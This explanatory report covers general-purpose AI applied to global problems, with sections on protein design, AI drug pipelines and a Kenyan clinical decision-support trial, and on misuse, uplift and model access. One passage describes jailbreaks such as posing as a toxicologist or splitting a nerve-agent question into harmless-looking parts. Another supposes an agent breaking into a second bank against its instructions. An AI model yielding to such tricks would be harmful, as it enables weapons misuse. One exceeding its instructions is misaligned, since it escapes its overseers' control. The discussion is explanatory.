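# Deploying general-purpose AI on global problems and limiting its misuse

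## General-purpose AI, global problems and dual use

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task without being built for any one of them. The main examples are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and can then answer questions, write computer code or summarize documents. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report, written by forty scientists from around the world, also describes useful applications in science, health and agriculture. The same abilities can also help someone make a weapon, break into a computer network or deceive the public, so anyone who tries to use these systems on large problems has to deal with the potential for misuse.

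### What makes a system general-purpose

Developers build a language model in stages. They first expose it to billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, while an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. This gives the model broad knowledge. Further training on narrower material, with rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones, makes it usable. The developer then adds a chat window, web search, filters and other software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the trained network, such as GPT-5, a model and the finished product, such as ChatGPT, a system. The difference matters for safety because some safeguards are built into the model and others into the software around it.

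An AI weather model can use the same kind of network, but it learns from records of temperature, pressure and wind. It produces a forecast and cannot answer questions about other subjects, such as a rash.

The European Union's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", which is hard to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the weights and similar numbers) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. Language gets special treatment because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and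 the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

The rule does not hold when a model's actual range of tasks contradicts it. A model trained only on weather patterns with 10^24 operations uses ten times the threshold amount of computation but is still not general-purpose. A speech transcriber trained with the same amount of computation is not general-purpose either, even though it produces text and so meets the rule's criteria. The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how many different things it can do.

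AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, is an edge case. Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks in their field, but the Commission's rule would presumably exclude it, since it generates neither language nor pictures. AI agents, which plan and take actions with software tools, make the distinction between general-purpose and specialized AI even less clear, because a person who could never operate a protein-design program may be able to ask an agent to operate it.

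A narrow model is often the better choice for a well-defined task. The United Nations panel finds that task-specific AI brings measurable benefits where the task is clear, the data exist and an institution can deploy the tool deliberately. Weather forecasting meets these conditions. A rural nurse's work is more varied. A single day may include a feverish child, a drug label in a foreign language and a form for the district office, and a language model can give some help with all of them. This flexibility also means that nobody has settled in advance what the model is for. A weather model can only produce forecasts, whoever uses it, but the knowledge that lets a language model explain an infection to the nurse may also be useful to someone who intends harm.

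### What makes a problem global

A global problem here is one that affects very large numbers of people, does the most damage where relevant services or experts are scarce, and that no single body has the authority to solve. Tuberculosis, crop failure and extreme heat are examples, and they do the most damage where clinics, agronomists or forecasters are scarce. Scheduling a hospital's operating theaters can also be hard, but the hospital's management can fix the problem and can switch off a new AI tool that makes things worse.

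AI appeals in large part because expertise is scarce. An AI adviser that is clearly worse than a good doctor may still be better than no doctor. But a tool needs data, trained staff, working routines and institutions around it before it does any good, and places without doctors often lack these too. The United Nations panel likewise says that giving people access to AI tools does not produce equal benefit. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

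Control over the technology is even more lopsided. The panel cites estimates that the United States holds 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Most governments depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to local conditions. A health ministry may therefore have no say over how the model used in its clinics behaves, because that is decided by a developer who has never seen them.

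People often use general-purpose AI without any institution having decided to deploy it. According to one figure the panel reports, one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, and people have these conversations without waiting for a ministry to run a trial.

### Dual use in biology and in software

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Read loosely, this definition includes even kitchen knives, so the term is useful mainly in fields like biology, where the harm could reach a great many people and an onlooker cannot easily tell good uses from bad ones.

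*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement by the American AI developer Anthropic about one of its language models, gives two examples of dual use. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so someone who asks how to grow a virus in quantity and keep it stable may work at a vaccine plant or may want the virus itself. The second example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in humans. When controlled, the same effect helps patients with high blood pressure. A rule against helping anyone isolate toxins from venom would have looked sensible, but it would have hindered the development of a useful medicine.

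In both cases the harmful project and the beneficial one share their early steps and differ only later, in what the person does with the result. The wording of a request usually doesn't show which project it belongs to. Asking for a reason is of limited help, since a liar can give the same reason as a vaccine researcher, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Better evidence, such as who the person is, where they work and what else they have asked for, tends to lie outside the conversation.

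General-purpose models also change who can attempt such work. Several participants in a discussion of AI and biological risk, summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), worried most that language models give more people, some of them malicious, access to biological knowledge and problem-solving. Others worried more about specialized biological design tools, which may extend what an expert can do. Because these dangers differ, a measure that stops an amateur may do little to stop a trained virologist with a laboratory.

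The same structure is easier to see in software security. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name but never checks the length of what a user types. A longer entry spills into neighboring memory, and a carefully built one may let an outsider take control of the machine. A defender and an attacker must both do the same work to find the missing check. The defender then adds the check and releases a corrected version, while the attacker writes an entry that exploits the gap. An AI system that is good at finding such flaws therefore helps both of them.

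A software maker can sometimes repair a flaw within days of learning about it, and defenders who search first can close holes before anyone uses them, but nobody can protect a whole population against a new pathogen that quickly. This is a reason to be more cautious with biology than with code. The difference should not be overstated, because many organizations are slow to install repairs, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers linked to governments have used AI to study flaws that were already public. They considered it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. They also warn that a developer who blocks too many security questions will hamper defenders.

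### Misuse, uplift and access

Misuse, which Bengio and colleagues call malicious use, is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, a fraudster misuses a chatbot by having it write ten thousand personal-sounding letters asking for money.

Developers train their models to refuse some requests and add filters to catch others. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past these safeguards. For instance, if a model refuses to answer a question about a nerve agent, the user might pose as a toxicologist or split the question into parts that each look harmless.

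That a model will answer a dangerous question does not yet show that the answer makes anyone more dangerous. For this people in the field speak of uplift: how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the same person using other available tools. As a formula,

uplift = P(success with the AI system) − P(success with other available tools).

If 5 in 100 amateurs could complete some laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 20 in 100 could if they also had a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. This figure applies only to that group and task. The same model might barely help a professional, who would have succeeded anyway.

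Writers use "uplift" in different ways. Anthropic explains significant uplift as giving an actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", which is an extreme case where the chance of success without the model is close to zero. Under the comparative definition, a model can provide uplift even when every fact it supplies is in a library, because finding the right facts and applying them to the case at hand may be most of the work.

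Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. If anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous advice, a second model that gives the same advice equally well adds little risk. Marginal risk depends on uplift, how many people would attempt the misuse, and how bad the result would be. By measuring it, developers can avoid blaming a new model for dangers that existed before it. Its weakness is that the baseline rises as more capable models are released. If each model helps criminals slightly more than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk, while the total risk keeps growing.

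How much a developer can do to limit misuse depends on how people access the model. Structured access means letting people use a model through a service the developer controls, without giving them the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is a current example. Only vetted organizations can use it, and by default Anthropic retains their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. The general public gets the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. This is also structured access, because Anthropic keeps the weights and can tighten a filter if it fails to stop misuse.

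An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes models in this form, so a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records abroad. Criminals can also run one unmonitored, and if they can retrain it to stop refusing requests, they don't need a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues see large benefits in such models for research and for people with few resources. They also note that a developer cannot recall the weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than in closed models.

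### Misuse and misaligned behavior

AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, groups the ways AI can do harm by the kind of remedy that works: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Ordinary engineering practices, especially testing, can prevent many mistakes, such as a chatbot getting a dose wrong. Structural risks come from interactions among many people and systems, with no one clearly at fault, and each tends to need its own solution.

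Misalignment is easily confused with misuse. A misaligned system uses its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intended. Suppose a client hires an AI agent to test a bank's computer defenses. If the client lied about working for the bank and the agent breaks in as told, that is misuse. If the client was honest but the agent also breaks into a second bank, against its instructions, that is misalignment. The damage could be the same, but checking the client's identity would have prevented only the misuse, and a more obedient agent would have prevented only the misalignment.

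An obedient agent would have made the first break-in easier. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future AI agents with general intelligence could be catastrophic if misaligned, and would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans if aligned. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but that techniques that avoid this are possible in principle. The risk depends a good deal on whose intentions the system follows. For example, a model that refuses to help a poisoner follows its developer's intentions rather than its user's.

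Misaligned behavior is serious. The United Nations panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. But addressing misalignment requires different methods from limiting misuse, starting with better oversight of the system itself. The subject here is misuse, where the danger starts with a person.

### The order of the work

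Applying general-purpose AI to a global problem starts with choosing the problem and estimating what AI would add to the services people already have. The next step is to test it on a small scale, then on a large one. Health care is the most fully developed example. In weather, climate and energy, general-purpose systems must be shown to add something useful alongside models built for the task.

A developer with a new model has to find out whether it could help someone cause serious harm. To do this, many developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. They publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer then decides how widely to release the model. It may choose a staged release, in which it gives access to successively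 wider groups and decides before each step whether to continue.

If the general public gets access, the developer has to block dangerous requests, often with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs. This also blocks some vaccine researchers and security engineers, so a developer may set up a trusted access program that gives vetted people or organizations a less restricted version. Some misuse will still get through, and somebody has to detect it and respond. Governments may intervene at several of these points, before or after a release. The final question is how well these measures work, and how much of the evidence comes from the companies that developed the models.

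## Choosing a problem and estimating what AI can add

It is better to start from the problem than from what a model does well. The first task is to find the step that limits progress, meaning the one that would bring the most benefit if it became faster, cheaper or more reliable. The next is to check whether AI can act on that step. If it can, the remaining task is to estimate the benefit and compare it with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

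Speeding up the step that looks most laborious often does little to speed up the whole project. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a contract laboratory that had to confirm the identity and purity of a chemical sample. Anthropic gave the raw instrument files to one of its models, Claude Opus 5, which returned finished results in under 25 minutes. According to the laboratory's records, hands-on processing took about two minutes for each spectrum of the kind used to determine a molecule's structure. But the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, because its chemists analyze one molecule at a time and do other work in between. A tool that only sped up the processing would save minutes, while one that let the sample skip the queue could save most of the four days, though even that would be worth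 little if the next experiment could not start for another week.

### Estimating the benefit

A rough estimate needs five quantities:

net benefit = (people reached × share who use it × effect per use × value of the effect) − harms and costs

The people reached are those who could use the tool, which excludes a village without a phone signal. The share of them who do use it may be small. The effect per use is the difference between the outcome with the tool and the outcome without it, the same comparison that defines uplift for harmful tasks. The value of the effect expresses that difference in money or years of healthy life, so that a planner can compare different kinds of projects. Harms and costs include software, training, the time staff spend checking answers, and injuries from bad advice. The formula assumes one use per person. If people use the tool more than once, the planner multiplies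 the effect per use by the number of uses per person.

Suppose a health ministry offers an advice tool to 200,000 people and 30% of them use it once (all the numbers are invented). If one use in 1,000 prevents a hospital admission, the tool prevents 60 admissions, worth $24,000 at $400 each. The tool costs $15,000 to run and its mistakes do $6,000 of harm, so the net benefit is $3,000. If the tool actually prevents two admissions per 1,000 uses, the net benefit rises to $27,000. If it prevents only half an admission per 1,000 uses, the ministry loses $9,000. If the same $15,000 could pay for extra nursing hours with a net benefit of $20,000, the ministry should buy the tool only if it has good reason to believe the most optimistic of the three estimates.

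The effect per use is also the term that planners usually guess. A developer can count users, and economists have published values for many health outcomes, but measuring an effect takes a comparison group, as in the Kenyan clinic trials covered in the next section. People often use a test score instead. A model that answers 90% of exam questions correctly may still change nothing for patients if nurses already know the answers or have no drugs to give.

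### Designing proteins that bind

Drug discovery is a useful example because AI has recently become very good at one step of it. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, called the target, and blocking or activating it. A molecule that attaches to the target is called a binder. Designers propose many candidates, a laboratory makes and tests them, and the share that bind is called the hit rate.

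Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a hit rate of nearly 50% for binders that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed against 12 targets, compared with the 10–15% that the company calls typical. The model had access to open-source design programs, and two outside organizations tested its designs. On three targets, its binders bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in public design competitions, although one entry that bound to a different part of a Nipah virus protein was about as good as Claude's best. Anthropic's announcement does not give the spending per target.

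An August 2026 campaign with two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, is much better documented. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that the models received a prompt of about 16,000 words on how an expert runs a design campaign, a list of targets, a cloud-computing account and a deadline. They read up on each target, chose where on its surface a binder should attach, ran publicly available design programs and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two contract laboratories then made and tested the designs without knowing which model had produced which. One of the 16 targets clumped together and gave no usable data. Of the 1,320 designs tested on the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and the models found at least one binder for 14 of those targets.

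The budgets in this campaign allow the kind of comparison the procedure calls for. In one format, Mythos Preview worked on 14 targets at once for 48 hours with $50,000 of computing, or about $3,600 per target. In the other, it had 24 hours and $10,000 for each target. On the 13 targets with usable data in both formats, the cheaper format produced 104 binders and the more expensive one 143. If the model spent its full budgets, each binder took roughly $450 of computing in the cheaper format and $900 in the other. Both formats found binders for the same 11 targets, so the extra money yielded more binders but no additional target. These figures cover only the rented processors that ran the design programs, and exclude laboratory work and the cost of running Claude, which Anthropic did not cap.

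Even in this case, no one has measured the effect per use. That would require giving protein engineers the same programs and budget, but not Claude, and comparing the results. Much of the hit rate may come from the design programs and the experts' knowledge in the prompt. The saving in labor looks better supported, since Anthropic says this work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

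In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models that work out a protein's shape by reasoning and writing code, whereas Claude had run other people's design programs. Specialized models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates for testing, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of the designs against five targets, and 35 (about 11%) bound. The Chinese report compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model that was among the programs Claude used.

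### Why these hit rates do not form a ranking

The hit rates of 50%, 27% and 11% are not directly comparable because targets differ enormously in difficulty. In Anthropic's August campaign, 72 of 90 designs bound TREM2, a receptor on the surface of cells, and none of 90 bound maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface leaves a binder little to grip. With the same models, Anthropic would have reported a hit rate of 65% if it had tested only its three easiest targets, and under 2% if it had tested only maltose-binding protein and BBF-14, an artificial protein. OpenAI's average also depends heavily on one target. In *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*, the Japanese news site oaoage (2026) lists 18 of the 35 hits under one protein, IL-17A, and only one under TrkA.

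Hit rates also depend on the kind of molecule. The Latent Labs Team's *Latent-X* (2025) reports that macrocyclic peptides, which are small ring-shaped chains, had hit rates above 90% on every target tested. OpenAI's hit rate rose to 70% when its models redesigned the binding loops of six existing antibody fragments, a task that starts from molecules known to work.

The hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit. Scientists measure the strength of binding by the concentration at which a binder occupies half of its target, so a lower concentration means tighter binding. Anthropic calls a binder high-affinity if this concentration is below 10 nanomolar. Only 90 of the 1,320 August designs met this stricter standard, which lowers the hit rate from 27% to 7%. The two contract laboratories also disagreed on about one in nine of the designs they both measured. Shanehsazzadeh settled these cases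 with a rule written after the results came in, but this made little difference, since using one laboratory's results alone would have given 336 binders instead of 354.

Anthropic's 10–15% baseline has the same weakness, because the company calculated it from a public database that pools many teams' designs against many targets. The competitions run by Adaptyv Bio, one of the two contract laboratories, are a closer match because the targets and the laboratory are the same. On the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. To be fair, Adaptyv Bio limited its own comparison to small proteins designed from scratch. But the competitors had different budgets, and Claude's reading list included results from the RBX1 competition, so Shanehsazzadeh does not treat the comparison as a controlled benchmark.

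The progress is still real. Getting usable binders for most targets in a day or two, with hardly any human labor, is a large change for protein engineers. How much it helps patients depends on the rest of the process.

### What a faster first step is worth

Going from a new target to an approved drug in the United States takes roughly 10 to 15 years, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. The cost can reach $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). After finding a binder, developers have to turn it into something that survives in the body, test it in animals, and take it through three phases of human trials and a regulator's review. Anthropic points out that small designed proteins like Claude's are not a standard type of drug.

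If the whole process takes T years, one step takes t years, and AI makes that step s times faster, then

new total = T − t + t/s

Anthropic says its own protein designers sped up "aspects of the drug design process" about ten times with Claude Mythos 5. In a 12-year process with 1.5 years of early design, we can generously assume that this speed-up applies to all of early design. The new total is then 12 − 1.5 + 0.15 = 10.65 years, which is 1.35 years, or 11%, shorter. A hundredfold speed-up would save only another seven weeks, and eliminating design time entirely would save just 1.5 years in total. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

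An 11% time saving can still be worth a lot. If a drug helps 100,000 people a year, having it 1.35 years sooner means 135,000 more patient-years of treatment. Cheap design also lets researchers try targets that nobody would have paid a specialist to work on, which matters for rare diseases. But the extra candidates must compete for the same trial sites, patients and money.

Most drugs that enter trials fail, and AI could do more good by raising the success rate than by saving time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 33% pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25–30% pass phase 3, which tests it on hundreds or thousands of patients. At these rates, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. Axios gives a higher figure of one in ten. If the FDA's other rates stayed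 the same, raising the phase 2 rate from 33% to 50% would increase the number of successful drugs by about half, even if development were no faster.

Whether AI does this is uncertain. Few AI-discovered drugs have reached trials. Bilodeau reports that those drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last in later trials. A well-made molecule can be safe and bind tightly to its target but still fail later if the target has little to do with the disease. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the candidate never got past an early trial.

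### How far AI-designed drugs have come

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of autumn 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on November 18, lists one candidate that has completed phase 3 trials and at least two others in phase 3.

The drug furthest along is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two phase 3 trials, around 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. The FDA should decide on it in the first quarter of 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug". Axios wrote in April 2026 that no fully AI-designed drug had made it through phase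 3, which is true only if "fully" is read strictly enough to exclude zasocitinib.

The label fits rentosertib better. The drug is for a scarring disease of the lungs, and its developer, Insilico Medicine, used generative AI to find both the target and the molecule. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters on placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short. A phase 3 trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026. The third drug, Generate Biomedicines' asthma antibody GB-0895, is in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each, and its maker describes it as "optimized using AI".

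These drugs are evidence about older, mostly specialized methods. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. On a 12-year schedule, a binder that Claude designed in August 2026 would reach patients in the late 2030s, so funders today must decide whether to pay for such work before they know how it turns out.

### Shortening trials and regulation

The bottleneck calculation assumes that AI does not shorten the other ten and a half years, which may be too pessimistic. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial treats each patient for one year, but the main results are not due until October 2029, about three years after the first dose. Biology sets the year of treatment, but much of the remaining time is spent finding patients, running dozens of hospital sites and handling data. Enrollment is also slow for GB-0895, whose trial had its first patient in January 2026 and is not expected to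 be full until 2028. If AI could cut two years of this work to one by finding eligible patients faster and taking over paperwork, it would save nearly as much time as a tenfold speed-up in design.

AI could save less time in the regulator's review itself. The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September 2026 under its faster "priority" procedure, and a decision by March would come within about seven months. AI might do more by helping to assemble the application beforehand, or by giving regulators enough confidence to accept a smaller trial. Accepting a smaller trial would require a change of rules as well as better software. Anthropic itself says that many parts of speeding up drug development have "more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks" than with scientific ability.

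So far, the evidence that AI can shorten trials is mostly statements of intent. Anthropic wants Claude to support the whole process from discovery to commercialization, and its call for projects on rare genetic diseases has a track for young biotechnology companies trying to speed up clinical development. Neither shows that a trial has finished sooner because of AI. A drug company could test the idea fairly cheaply by giving AI recruitment software to a random half of the hospitals in a trial and comparing how quickly the two halves enroll patients.

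### Credits, seats and partnerships

AI developers also try to steer their models toward problems that the market neglects by giving researchers free or subsidized access. Anthropic's AI for Science program offered up to $20,000 in credits per researcher when it opened, according to UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). The limit is now $50,000 per project. Anthropic has also opened 10,000 subscription seats for scientists for one year. Standard seats are free, and larger ones cost $15 a month. The head of a research group at an academic or nonprofit institution has to apply and can then add the rest of the group. Biologists and chemists get only the company's Opus models, because the stronger Fable models block professional biology requests.

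Anthropic has reported a little about what the credits achieved. *Claude Team plan for scientists* mentions "hundreds of projects", and *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) presents case studies. In the formula, the number of projects measures reach, while the case studies concern the effect per use. But a company naturally picks its successes, and a good scientist with free credits might have done well without them. Publishing the results of every funded project, alongside those of applicants who narrowly missed out, would be far more informative. The plan's page gives prices and eligibility rules for the seats, but no results.

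Credits are also limited because they pay only for Claude. As the bottleneck calculation implies, a biologist whose project is waiting for laboratory tests may have more use for $50,000 in cash. But credits probably cost the developer less than their list price, so the company may not have been willing to give the same amount in cash.

Partnerships with foundations or public laboratories can fill this gap, since the partner can pay for experiments, trials or clinic staff that a software company does not provide. They also bring in people who know which step is slowing progress. OpenAI, for instance, works with Los Alamos National Laboratory on designing proteins and catalysts. Axios mentioned this work when it reported the launch of GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI offers only to approved organizations, but gave no results.

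## Testing and expanding AI in health care

A careful health program expands its use of an AI tool in stages, because good exam scores do not show that the tool will help patients. The program tests the tool on realistic local cases, runs it alongside clinicians without showing them its output, fits it to their routine and measures its effect on patients in a randomized trial. It then keeps monitoring the tool as more clinics adopt it.

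The best-documented example is AI Consult, which checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a year's internship. In one large study, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors, but a later trial did not show that their patients did better.

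### Realistic cases and safety reviews

A realistic test uses questions that health workers actually ask. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026) tested models on questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, because few existing test sets resemble clinics with so little staff and equipment. Such a test is cheap, puts no patient at risk and can rule out a bad model, but it can't show what a clinician will do with the answers.

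To find that out, someone has to compare the notes before and after the advice. Penda's quality team did this for 100 random cases soon after the first version of AI Consult was introduced in 2024, and rated none of the advice unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and judged the advice actively harmful in 115 encounters (7.8%). Of the harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes. But in 118 encounters, clinicians who used the tool completely removed a risk from their initial notes.

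If 7.8% of all advice was harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 cases would be less than one in a thousand, so luck is a poor explanation for the clean audit. Penda's team probably applied a more lenient standard, which is a good reason not to let an organization be the only judge of its own tool.

### From a button to an automatic check

In the first version, the clinician had to click a button during the visit, choose what to ask about and wait for feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. In the safety review, clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. Asking for advice interrupted the visit, and a clinical officer at Penda may see five or six patients an hour. A clinician who is sure of a diagnosis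 also has little reason to ask, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians don't have to ask for its advice. They type into the electronic medical record as usual. Each time they finish a field, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medications, and click elsewhere, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It also sends a long instruction that describes Penda's clinics, summarizes treatment guidelines and gives examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a check mark, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can keep their original decision.

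In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The tool works only from the notes, so it could not have raised this alert if nobody had recorded the heart rate.

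Much of the development work went into the timing and number of alerts. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts for every gap in a patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have taken more time than the clinics had, so Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red alerts for omissions such as missing vital signs. Before Penda added the green check mark, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. When many people used the tool at once, it became so slow that the advice came too late to be useful, which Penda discovered only by watching clinicians at work.

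### Running the tool silently

AI Consult can also run in what its developers call shadow mode, where the clinician sees none of its output. Reviewers can then check how often it would have raised an alert, and whether those alerts would have been right, before any advice reaches a clinician.

Penda used shadow mode to create a comparison group. From January 30, 2025, a random half of the clinicians in each clinic saw the alerts, while the tool ran silently for the other half. At first, seeing the alerts made almost no difference, and 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software more reliable, had respected colleagues coach the others and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other.

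Running a tool silently creates an ethical problem when nobody looks at the alerts in time. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the silent version raised several red alerts. In the group with visible alerts, an infant with low oxygen died although the tool had recommended giving oxygen. The clinician may never have seen that recommendation, because the red alerts did not display reliably in the first weeks. A program that runs a tool silently could have a doctor review the most serious alerts the same day.

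### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues used this rollout to study nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics up to April 18, 2025. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, without knowing which clinicians had seen the AI's advice. The two lowest grades counted as errors. In the main study period, which began on March 1, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

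AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits and one treatment error in every 13.9. Korom and colleagues divided Penda's 400,000 annual visits by these numbers and concluded that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

These totals are probably too high. Penda recorded 87,931 visits during the 79 days of the study, a rate of about 406,000 a year, so the 400,000 seems to include visits of every type. But a third of those visits were of types the study excluded, such as requests for over-the-counter medicine. If AI Consult makes no difference to those, the totals fall to about 15,000 and 19,000.

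The results also depend on what the physicians counted as an error. The published figures imply that they found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, and a diagnostic error in about a third. When two physicians graded the same notes, they agreed only modestly on whether there was an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, reviewers at the University of California, San Francisco praised how Penda introduced the tool but suspected that the unusually high starting error rate had inflated the benefit. OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

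Penda phoned the study's patients eight days after their visits, and 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

### The randomized trial of patient outcomes

A more demanding test followed almost at once. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomized clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learns something from the tool with one patient will remember it with the next. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

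The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which patients' clinicians had used AI.

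Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a difference.

The raw percentages slightly favor working without AI, but the adjusted figure, which allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians, favors AI. The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients tend to do worse whoever treats them, the raw totals make AI look worse than it is. After adjustment, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but anything from 13 fewer to one more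 is plausible. NPR's report of a "23% decrease in treatment failures" refers to the adjusted odds, and it notes that the result was not statistically significant.

Among the other outcomes, those that reviewers judged from the quality of the notes improved, and most of the rest did not change detectably.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio, AI compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
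| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 (1.24–2.27) |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Incorrect malaria prescription | 0.76 (0.17–3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Patient classified as at risk of diabetes | 0.88 (0.78–0.98) |
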